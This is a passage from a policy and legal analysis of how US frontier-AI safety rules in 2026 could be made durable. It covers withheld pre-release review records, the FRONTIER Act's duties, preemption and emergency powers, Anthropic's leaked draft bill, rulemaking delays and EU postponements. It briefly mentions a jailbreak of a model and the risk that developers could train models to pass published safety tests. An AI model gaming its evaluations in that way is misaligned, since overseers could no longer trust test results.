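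The two sides in the records case agreed on a narrower request in September, but on October 30 the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the government's list of 30 records, which total 60 pages:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, is the only record that the government cited on legal authority.
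- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

The messages confirm that the government has been approving who may use unreleased models. The draft order predates the framework by two months, so it can hardly explain the legal basis of the terms officials later settled on.

The government relied partly on the exemption for classified records to justify withholding the framework, although the spokesperson's remark in August had suggested that the framework was unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on whether the government may withhold the records.

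### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

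The accord is public, unlike the framework, so outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But missing a voluntary deadline does not by itself break the law. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive under section 5 of the FTC Act, but it would have to prove that the promise mattered to customers, and its commissioners would have to want to bring the case.

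### Fast action and missing standards

Supporters of informal control can point to how long rules take. Notice and comment for HTI-1 took nine months. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, attackers could have used Fable 5 throughout such a process, and a public notice would have told them what to look for. The Center for American Progress, a center-left group, calls the result "de facto licensing" but accepts that a president may need power to act against a dangerous model and that Commerce's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Informal measures can also be a first step. OpenAI called its limited launch short-term and said it was helping the government develop a "repeatable process" for later models.

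Critics on the right and the left object to the lack of published rules. R Street complains that Commerce published no criteria, gave no notice and took no similar action against GPT-5.5, although the same jailbreak reportedly worked on it. It also doubts that the controls would have achieved much, because an American could have asked the model a question and forwarded the answer abroad. The Center for American Progress worries that under secret rules the government could give one political party, but not the other, early access to a new model before an election.

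Anthropic did not oppose government power in principle. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. Some people in the industry wanted to return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Biden's order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

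The argument from speed is convincing for the first few days, but it does not explain why Commerce gave no public reasons in the following weeks, when it could have described the risk in general terms without revealing the jailbreak. The argument is even weaker for the framework, which officials had about two months to write. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object, while withholding the test details that must stay secret so that developers can't train their models to pass.

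### Easy to end and easy to repeat

| Measure | Why companies comply | How the government can end it | Main obstacle to a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter under ECRA | Civil and criminal penalties | Another letter | No review under the APA |
| Pre-release framework | A wish to cooperate, or fear of a letter | An announcement, or simply ceasing to hold reviews | No formal duty to challenge |
| September accord | Their own public promise | An announcement | No formal duty to challenge |

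A company that objects to the framework would have to show that it is binding in practice. Courts sometimes treat guidance as a binding rule when an agency applies it that way, and OpenAI's delay would be useful evidence. But the company would need to sue the officials who decide when it can release its next model.

A First Amendment challenge might be stronger if officials demanded changes to what a model says. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech it dislikes, even through informal pressure.

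The same features make the controls easy to drop. Lutnick lifted them after 18 days without having to answer comments or explain what had changed. A new president who thought the reviews useless could stop them just as quickly, and anyone who wanted them to continue could not use *State Farm* to challenge the decision. A trusted partner that lost early access would probably have no legal claim to it.

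R Street notes that this administration or a later one can now use export controls in this way against any AI company, including for reasons unrelated to safety. A court could still reject Commerce's theory about remote access, and Congress could settle the question by passing the House bill.

Until then, the framework depends on companies believing that a refusal would bring a letter, and a developer with good lawyers might risk refusing. A developer could also avoid the reviews by publishing its model's weights, since the framework excludes open models and the export regulations generally do not cover published information. Anyone could then download the model, including the foreign users the June letter was meant to exclude.

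## Legal designs that make a safety rule hard to undo

The government could drop its 2026 controls on frontier models as easily as it had imposed them, because they rested on letters and private understandings. To last, a safety rule has to survive lawsuits, a new president, and officials who do not enforce it. Congress can also preempt a state rule. Each design below addresses only some of these threats, and a few make another threat worse.

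### Express power, and duties that need no rule

A statute that expressly grants an agency the power to issue a rule protects that rule against the claim that the agency exceeded its authority. For example, a statute could let a hypothetical Office of Model Testing require tests before a model's release. Such a statute also leaves challengers little room to invoke the major questions doctrine.

Congress has not passed such a statute for frontier models, so the evidence comes from other fields. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a subsidy program for phone and internet service. It rejected the claim that Congress had given the FCC too much legislative power, because the statute specified the program's purpose and whom it should serve. A drafter can therefore let an agency choose the tests without much risk to the statute.

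But the next head of the Office can use the same discretion to require very little. Congress can prevent that by writing the duty into the statute, for example by requiring developers to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons and to file the results before releasing it. No agency head can repeal a statutory duty, and a developer who wants to escape it has to challenge the statute, usually on constitutional grounds.

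Officials can still decline to enforce a statute. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. Three days later President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it, and he renewed the order several times. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so no state or rival company could use it against the app stores that kept distributing TikTok. A statutory duty to test AI models would be just as vulnerable to non-enforcement if it had a single enforcer.

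### A full record, and a rule that can lose a part

A full record helps an agency defend its rule and makes repeal harder. Because EPA had already published its evidence, the 2024 soot standard survived in court after the agency changed sides. The Office should likewise publish what tests found in particular models and give its own reasons for its thresholds. BIS largely failed to do this in its 2024 proposal on reports by AI developers.

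A rulemaking record delays a repeal but does not prevent it, as the fate of HTI-1's AI requirements shows. An agency that spends too long answering comments may also have only a proposed rule by inauguration day.

A severability clause helps the rest of a rule survive when a court strikes down part of it. Suppose the Office requires developers to test their models and publish the results, and a court rejects the publication duty as compelled speech. If the two duties are severable, testing can continue. A court will ask whether the remaining part still works and whether the agency would have adopted it alone, so the clause needs an explanation. EPA's pollution rule in *Ohio v. EPA* had a severability clause, but the agency had not explained why a plan designed for 23 states would still make sense with far fewer, and this hurt its case.

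When one part is invalid, courts try harder to save the rest of a statute than the rest of an agency rule. In 2020 the Supreme Court found that the robocall ban's exception for calls collecting government debts violated the First Amendment. Seven justices voted to strike only the exception and keep the ban, which the FCC later applied to AI voices.

### Deadlines and outside enforcers

Officials who dislike a statute may never write the rules it calls for. The APA lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed," and a fixed deadline makes that claim much easier to prove. The court can order the agency to act but cannot choose the rule's content. In 2017 a federal appeals court gave EPA 90 days to propose new limits on lead dust in homes, eight years after advocacy groups asked for them. EPA issued limits in 2019, the same court found them inadequate in 2021,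 and EPA finished stricter ones in 2024.

The plaintiff also needs standing. A laboratory waiting for a license to test AI models loses business while the agency delays, so it can probably sue. A statute that creates paid work for outside testers therefore gives them both a reason and a right to defend it.

If states can enforce a federal duty, it can still be enforced when the federal government declines to act, as it did in the TikTok case. The statute that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives states this power. In February 2025 the bureau dropped a case against Capital One over interest on savings accounts, and in May New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts.

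The robocall statute goes further by letting people who receive illegal calls sue for $500 or more per call. In March 2024 the League of Women Voters and several voters sued over the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, partly under that statute.

Private suits work less well against catastrophic risks. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue in federal court over a violation that did them no concrete harm, even if Congress gave them the right to sue. A person living near an AI company that skips a safety test has not been harmed yet, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. State attorneys general are more plausible enforcers, though a court might also ask them how the violation injured their state or its residents.

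### Agency independence after Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the past century, Congress could partly shield a regulatory commission from the White House by giving its members fixed terms and letting the president fire them only for cause. The Supreme Court approved this in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the FTC.

Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," the only grounds the FTC Act allowed. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* recounts that a district court ordered her reinstatement because of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal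 Protections* (2026).

Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes his conclusion that the president must be able to remove subordinates who use that power, so that they stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people." People who want AI regulation to follow elections can welcome this, because voters who dislike the regulation will know that the president is responsible for it.

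The same day, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook argue her case when Trump fired her for cause. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow. An AI regulator is unlikely to get the same treatment, because in 2025 the Court described the Fed as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity."

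Roberts left Congress free to set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions," as the Government Accountability Office already does. A similar office could probably test AI models and report to Congress, but it could not fine a developer or block a release. Congress could also require developers to hire private auditors. The president cannot fire these auditors, but an official who licenses them could still pressure them.

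### State laws and private commitments

A state law can keep a duty in force after the federal government drops its own. California adopted SB 53 months after Trump revoked the federal reporting duty for AI developers, and a year of pressure from federal agencies has not displaced it. But a state legislature can change its mind, as Colorado's did in 2026, and Congress can preempt state law where the agencies cannot.

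Companies may also keep a practice after the government stops requiring it. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the first Trump administration was planning, and in 2020 they signed binding agreements. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so they benefited from a predictable standard. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the deal and closed it without bringing charges.

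The closest equivalent for AI is the advice that hospitals write HTI-1's 31 items into their purchase contracts. It is too early to know whether many will. Such terms may not last, since Anthropic's contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons held only until the Pentagon decided to punish the company for them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they introduced a narrower bill with two more sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, covers "frontier models," which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

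| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

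A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules through notice and comment, with three sets due within 180 days. That is a short time for a new office, given that HTI-1 took nine months from proposal to final rule. A rushed office might meet the deadline but with a record too thin to survive a lawsuit.

The bill limits that risk by putting many duties directly into the statute. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks within a year of enactment, even if the Under Secretary had not finished the rules. A developer that violated these duties could face a penalty of $1 million a day, and both the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue. The bill thus combines express delegation, statutory duties, deadlines and outside enforcers.

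A hostile administration could still do a great deal of damage without repealing anything:

- **License nobody.** The very large developers' duty to hire a verification organization begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one. The bill sets no deadline for granting a license, so if the Under Secretary never grants one, the duty never begins.
- **Keep the states out.** A state attorney general must opt in before suing, under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. A state could claim a right to opt in without them, but it would have to win that argument first.
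- **Sue and settle.** A federal suit blocks or pauses a state suit over the same violations. If the Justice Department then settled cheaply and the court entered the settlement as a binding judgment, the state's case might be over.
- **Raise the thresholds.** The Under Secretary may increase the amounts of computing, revenue and spending that trigger the duties, but may not lower them. The new levels must still cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, which gives a court something to enforce.

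The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term. The bill also lacks a severability clause, though courts usually try to save the rest of a statute even without one. It defines a frontier developer partly by referring to "subsection (l)" of a list whose items have numbers instead of letters. A judge would probably read this as the twelfth item, but Congress could easily prevent the dispute by correcting the reference.

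### What its preemption clause would displace

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, as the intended targets.

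California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new" because they existed before the federal act. It would probably lose, since the clause stops states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. The sponsors could remove the doubt by deleting "new" from the clause.

The savings clauses protect generally applicable laws, state rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, laws protecting minors, and a state's decisions about the AI it buys. Applied to some real and possible state duties, the text would probably work like this:

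| State duty | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Publish safety protocols (SB 53) | Displaced |
| Tell the state when someone steals a model's weights | Displaced, unless a general law on data theft requires it |
| Summarize training data (California's AB 2013) | Survives, because it does not concern catastrophic risk |
| Explain automated decisions to rejected applicants (Colorado) | Survives, for the same reason |
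| Test a model in-house for help with bioweapons, and hold it back if it fails | Probably survives |

The last result is odd because the clause covers disclosure, outside auditing and reporting but does not mention safety measures themselves, so a state that lost its transparency law might replace it with a stricter law on what developers must do. A developer would respond that Congress meant to settle the whole subject, and might point to a savings clause that protects state rules on users only if those rules impose no substantive obligations on model development.

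The phrase "generally applicable" would also cause lawsuits. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025) found very little agreement among experts about what it means in this context. Just Security suggests that legislators borrowed the phrase from constitutional law, where it serves a different purpose, and that courts may interpret it in ways legislators don't expect. The FRONTIER Act adds that a law saved from preemption must not "target" AI developers. This helps courts classify an old negligence rule, but not a general product safety law that a state amends to mention AI.

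The preemption clause's section on incident reports applies to safety or security incidents involving any "AI model," while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. The maker of a smaller model would have no federal duty to report a theft of its weights, and no state could impose a specific duty to do so. Preemption would also begin on enactment, up to a year before federal law required developers to publish a framework.

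### Floor or ceiling?

Most of the published criticism addressed the June draft, whose preemption clause was broader but lasted only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower and has no end date. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling" and stopped states from responding to new harms. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft a "disastrous proposal."

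The research group LawAI described the draft as a true bipartisan compromise, unpopular on all sides. It opposed passing the draft as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The FRONTIER Act narrows the preemption but still preempts the three state laws that matter most for frontier safety.

Supporters of a single standard have a good argument about cost, because a company does not become safer by reporting the same incident to four governments in four formats. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI framework must preempt state law because a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte likewise promotes the FRONTIER Act as a "single, clear national standard." Supporters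 also have a political argument, because preemption may be what Republicans want in return for new federal duties. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, thinks preempting state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise.

Under floor preemption, the federal act would set minimum duties and states could add to them. The California Attorney General asked Congress for this approach in November 2025, while legislators were considering preemption in a defense bill. Floor preemption would protect against every way described above of weakening the FRONTIER Act, because SB 53 would remain in force even if the Under Secretary did nothing. But it would give up most of the uniformity the industry wants.

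As a compromise, federal law could preempt a state duty only while an equivalent federal duty is in force. Federal car safety law already works roughly this way. The FRONTIER Act's clause has no such condition, which is the bill's most important defect for durability, though one added sentence could fix it. If a court struck down the federal publication duty under the First Amendment but left the rest of the Act in force, states still could not require disclosure. A state requirement with the same wording would probably be unconstitutional too, but a milder one might not be. If the Under Secretary never licensed a verification organization, states could not require outside verification either.

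As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Sources told Semafor that a planned Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. On December 2, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption at an event covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

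### How the emergency power would work

The FRONTIER Act would also replace improvised letters with a defined power to stop a model. It covers an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model contributes in certain ways. If the bill had been law when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the steps would have been:

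1. Lutnick issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. He has to warn Anthropic first, unless he explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
2. The order describes the danger with reasonable particularity and states what would end the restriction. Congress receives a copy within three days.
3. Anthropic has ten days to request a hearing, and Lutnick must decide within 30 days of the request. He has the burden of showing adequate evidence.
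4. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, so the longest restriction without a fresh finding is 45 + 90 = 135 days.
5. Anthropic can challenge the final order as arbitrary and capricious in the federal district court in Washington.

Until a final order exists, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional claims. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so Anthropic would have received written reasons and possibly a hearing, but probably no judgment. That is still much more than the company received under the export control statute.

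The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way. But an official could avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as espionage or a supply chain risk, or by giving no reason, as Lutnick did in June. A court would then have to infer the real reason. The provision mentions only developers, so it would not give customers such as Legion LegalTech a right to sue.

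### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

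Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same standard for blocking a model, but they differ on whether a judge rules before or after the model is blocked. The FRONTIER Act has the Secretary stop the model first, and a judge later reviews whether that decision was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the government persuades a judge that the danger exists. In the June dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, a secretary could reasonably have acted on the administration's account of the danger, but a judge who also heard Anthropic's account might well have refused the order.

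Anthropic has an interest in making itself hard to stop. Officials have also recently acted against it on weak grounds, as Judge Lin found in the Pentagon case. Requiring a court's approval protects a developer from an official who dislikes its politics, and a court can act quickly. The judge in xAI's Minnesota case ruled on a temporary order four days after the company sued. But four days could be too long if a model is already helping people attack hospitals, and the government may not understand a new danger well enough to prove it. A short provisional order followed by automatic review in court would deal with both concerns better than either text does.

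Letting evaluators work without a license would make a safety rule more durable, because a hostile official couldn't block outside evaluation by refusing to license anybody. But it seems weaker than requiring licenses, because a developer could hire a friendly evaluator. Congress could get most of the benefits of both approaches by requiring licenses but letting developers use other qualified evaluators whenever no licensed one is available.

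Both texts leave the decision to block a model with the federal government. Under either design, no one could force an unwilling administration to use that power.

### Which features answer which threats

In this table, "AI" marks a judgment based on what happened to AI measures, "other" marks one based on other fields, and "argument" marks one that no case has tested. A dash means the feature does not address the threat.

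| Feature | Lawsuit | New president | Non-enforcement | Preemption of state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express delegation | Helps (other) | Little help (argument) | – | – |
| Duties in the statute | Helps (argument) | Helps (other) | Fails with a single enforcer (other) | – |
| Full record | Helps (other) | Delays repeal (AI) | – | – |
| Severability clause | Limits the loss (other) | – | – | – |
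| Statutory deadlines | Can hurt, by rushing the record (argument) | Can force a rule, but not a strong one (other) | Little help once the rule exists (argument) | – |
| Enforcement by states | – | Helps (other) | Helps (other) | – |
| Enforcement by private parties | – | Helps with calls (AI), less with catastrophic risk (argument) | Same | – |
| Independent agency | – | No longer works for regulators like the FTC (other) | Same | – |
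| Parallel state laws | Mixed results (AI) | Helps (AI) | Helps (argument) | Safe from agencies so far (AI), exposed to Congress (other) |
| Contracts and company practice | – | Helps (other), but failed at the Pentagon (AI) | Helps (argument) | Helps (argument) |
| Preemption only while a federal duty is in force | – | Helps (argument) | Helps if the condition includes enforcement (argument) | Helps (other) |

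## Whether durable rules are too slow for AI

Most of the designs that protect a safety rule take time to build, and they protect bad rules as well as good ones. An agency can spend years on a record that will satisfy a court, while AI developers release new models every few months. If the rule proves wrong, the agency must repeat notice and comment to fix it. Legal scholars have debated since the early 1990s how long rulemaking takes, mostly using evidence from areas such as pollution and workplace safety.

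### How slow is rulemaking?

McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that notice and comment had "ossified" because courts, presidents and Congress had added requirements to a once simple process since the 1970s. He blamed the courts most, because an agency that expects arbitrary-and-capricious review must prepare an answer to every serious attack. On his account, agencies regulate less, take longer, abandon more proposals and turn to informal substitutes for rules. The letters and unpublished framework of 2026 are such substitutes, although the Trump administration also had political reasons to avoid a formal AI rule.

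Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these claims against the records of the Interior Department, which regulates areas including national parks, endangered species and mining. They collected 2,792 proposed and 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years before and after the start of 1976. Rulemaking slowed, with the share of rules finished within 200 days of being proposed falling from about 80% to about 40%. Even so, the department finished 90% of the later rules within roughly two years. It also issued over 50% more rules a year and completed 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% earlier.

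Part of the extra time went into explaining the rules. The average National Park Service notice of a final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had started answering comments in detail. In 1959 it could simply state that it had considered "all relevant matters presented."

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the ossification thesis concerns the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects, not ordinary rules. He admitted that its supporters, himself included, had often described it too broadly. He also objected that the Yackees measured rulemaking time from the proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution had found that the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and a year and a half finishing the rule. Pierce acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically studied the most important rules across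 the government.

Three other counts cover rules closer to the kind he had in mind. They are GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen that Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarizes, and the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?*

| Count | Rules | Starting point | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 major or otherwise significant rules, 2006–2008 | The agency's estimate of when work began | Average of just over 4 years, range from about 1 to nearly 14 |
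| Public Citizen, in Legal Planet | Economically significant rules | First listing on the regulatory agenda | Average of about 2.5 years, almost 4 at EPA |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First listing on the regulatory agenda | Median of 401 days |

GAO warned that its 16 rules were not representative. Times also varied widely between agencies, from about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission to seven at the FDA. Public Citizen and Cato measured from the same starting point, so part of the gap between their figures is probably the difference between an average and a median. A few very slow rules raise an average a lot, and 40 of Cato's 361 rules took more than five years.

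An AI testing rule would be new, technical and contested, so Pierce's description probably fits it better than the Yackees'. But procedure is not the only cause of delay. GAO also found that rules slowed down when managers changed priorities. Cato points out that officials finished 61 major rules by the end of 2012 under two large statutes on finance and health care that Congress had passed in 2010. In GAO's sample, the Department of Transportation took 23 months to complete safety requirements for a new technology, human space flight. An AI rule could realistically take a year or two if the statute is clear and the agency head is determined, but four years would not be surprising otherwise.

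### A testing rule begun in January 2025

Suppose the hypothetical Office of Model Testing had started work on January 1, 2025, on a rule for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Suppose also that a developer sued at once and the case took as long as the one over EPA's soot standard, which lasted almost 28 months from the standard's publication to judgment, partly because EPA asked the court to wait after the change of president.

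| Pace of the rulemaking | Final rule | Judgment | Operations then needed to match a 10^26 model of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato's median | February 2026 | June 2028 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Public Citizen's average | July 2027 | November 2029 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| GAO's average | January 2029 | May 2031 | 8 × 10^22 |

The last column shows the position on the date of the final rule. It uses the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations two and a half years later (10^26 / 6^2.5). Nobody knows whether that rate will continue, so the lower rows are illustrations rather than forecasts.

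OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, GPT-5 that August, GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). A rule made at Cato's median pace would have been in force for only the last two of these releases. At Public Citizen's average pace, the Office would still have needed more than six months to finish the rule when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

The lawsuit would not necessarily add to the wait, because a final rule normally stays in force while a court considers it. However, Craig found that in the decisions that followed *Loper Bright*, challengers often persuaded judges to put a new rule on hold at the start. Even if the Office lost, it might be able to restore part of its policy. Yackee and Yackee describe a study of 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the D.C. Circuit sent a rule back to an agency. In all but five, the agency restored at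 least part of what it had wanted.

The problem with the threshold has already appeared. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude models had typically been too high. The Office could therefore have based its threshold on the best public estimates and unknowingly missed several leading models.

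The FRONTIER Act has the same defect. It uses the same threshold and does not let the Under Secretary lower it, so only Congress could correct the problem. Some of the most capable models of 2026 would fall outside the bill's definition. Anthropic would still have company-wide duties if it had trained at least one model above the threshold, but it would not have to publish the report that the bill requires for a model below it.

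Developers can calculate how much compute a model's training will use before it begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. A compute threshold therefore works reasonably well as an early trigger for reporting, but badly as the only test of which finished models are dangerous.

### Fixed duties with adjustable details

Congress could write the duty to test into a statute and let an agency update the technical details. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission can change that threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

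The weakness is that an official who can tighten a threshold can usually loosen it too. Congress could, for example, let the agency lower the threshold quickly but require notice and comment to raise it. Small developers could fairly object that the rule might then cover them with almost no warning.

An agency can also take a rule's technical details from a standard written by an outside body. That body can revise its standard without going through the APA, but American agencies generally have to adopt a specific edition. If the body publishes a better method for testing biological risk, the old edition remains the law until the agency makes another rule. The companies subject to a standard often help write it. The outside body may also finish its work late, as happened in Europe.

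### Europe's postponement

The AI Act is a statute of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. A new agency head could not repeal it. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, and the amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The requirements will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to systems built into products from August 2, 2028, a delay of a year. The original act set August 2027 as the date for systems built into products, although Leaseurope (2026), a trade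 group, gives August 2026 as the old date for both.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for amending the EU's AI Act was to make sure companies had the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. That is sensible, since a company can hardly follow a detailed duty before anyone has written the details. But politicians also promoted the amendments as reducing burdens and protecting Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU only gave itself more time.

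The European legislature took about eight months to change its statute, less than the ten months the American health department took to repeal HTI-1's AI requirements. Because the European rules were in a statute, officials could not change them on their own, but lawmakers could. Still, lawmakers postponed the duties instead of abolishing them, and the same amendments banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. An American agency that missed a similar deadline might have had no rule to postpone.

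### Reviews and expiry dates

Congress could order the agency to review its rule on a schedule, as it did for the soot standard. But changing the rule after a review would require another full rulemaking. The latest revision of the soot standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation "to change one number" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Reviewing a compute threshold every five years would be far too slow. Yearly reviews might leave the Office with no time for anything else, and would give every new administration an early opportunity to weaken the rule.

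Mandatory reviews may also be less useful than they seem. *Dynamic Rulemaking* questions the common assumption that agencies neglect their old rules unless they are required to review them. The study of EPA's air pollution rules that Pierce cites found that the agency kept changing many of them for years after they became final.

Caputo hopes that AI can help agencies process comments and help courts check the results, which could save months. But in most of GAO's 16 cases, the agency spent at least as long preparing the proposal as finishing the rule afterwards, so processing comments faster would not remove most of the delay. Interest groups can also use AI to write more comments.

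A sunset clause goes further than a review because the rule or statute expires on a fixed date unless it is renewed. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary statutes suit newly recognized risks, since legislators can act early and decide again when they know more. Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker make a related argument that Congress should regularly reconsider old grants of power. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Richard Pierce Responds to "Delegation and Time"*, Pierce's reply to them addressed whether Congress has the capacity to do this.

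His doubt is serious for AI, where Congress has not yet passed a statute on frontier models. If a testing duty were set to expire in 2030, its opponents would only have to prevent a vote to renew it. Nobody could then sue under *State Farm*, because no agency would have repealed anything.

The effect of a sunset clause depends on which provision expires. The June 2026 draft bill limited preemption to three years, so states would then have regained their power to regulate if Congress did nothing. Supporters of strong safety rules should much prefer that kind of sunset to one on the federal duties. Companies would like it less, since they would again face laws that differ from state to state.

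### Emergency orders that lapse

The remaining compromise is to let officials act immediately but make their orders temporary. The FRONTIER Act would do this for individual models, with each order expiring after 135 days unless the government makes a new finding.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a similar power over workplaces since 1970. It can issue an emergency standard without prior comment if workers face a grave danger, but it must then complete an ordinary rule within six months. That deadline looks hard to meet, since Cato found that OSHA's four major rules from 2005 to 2014 took an average of ten years. OSHA used this power to issue its vaccine-or-test rule in 2021, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule about ten weeks later.

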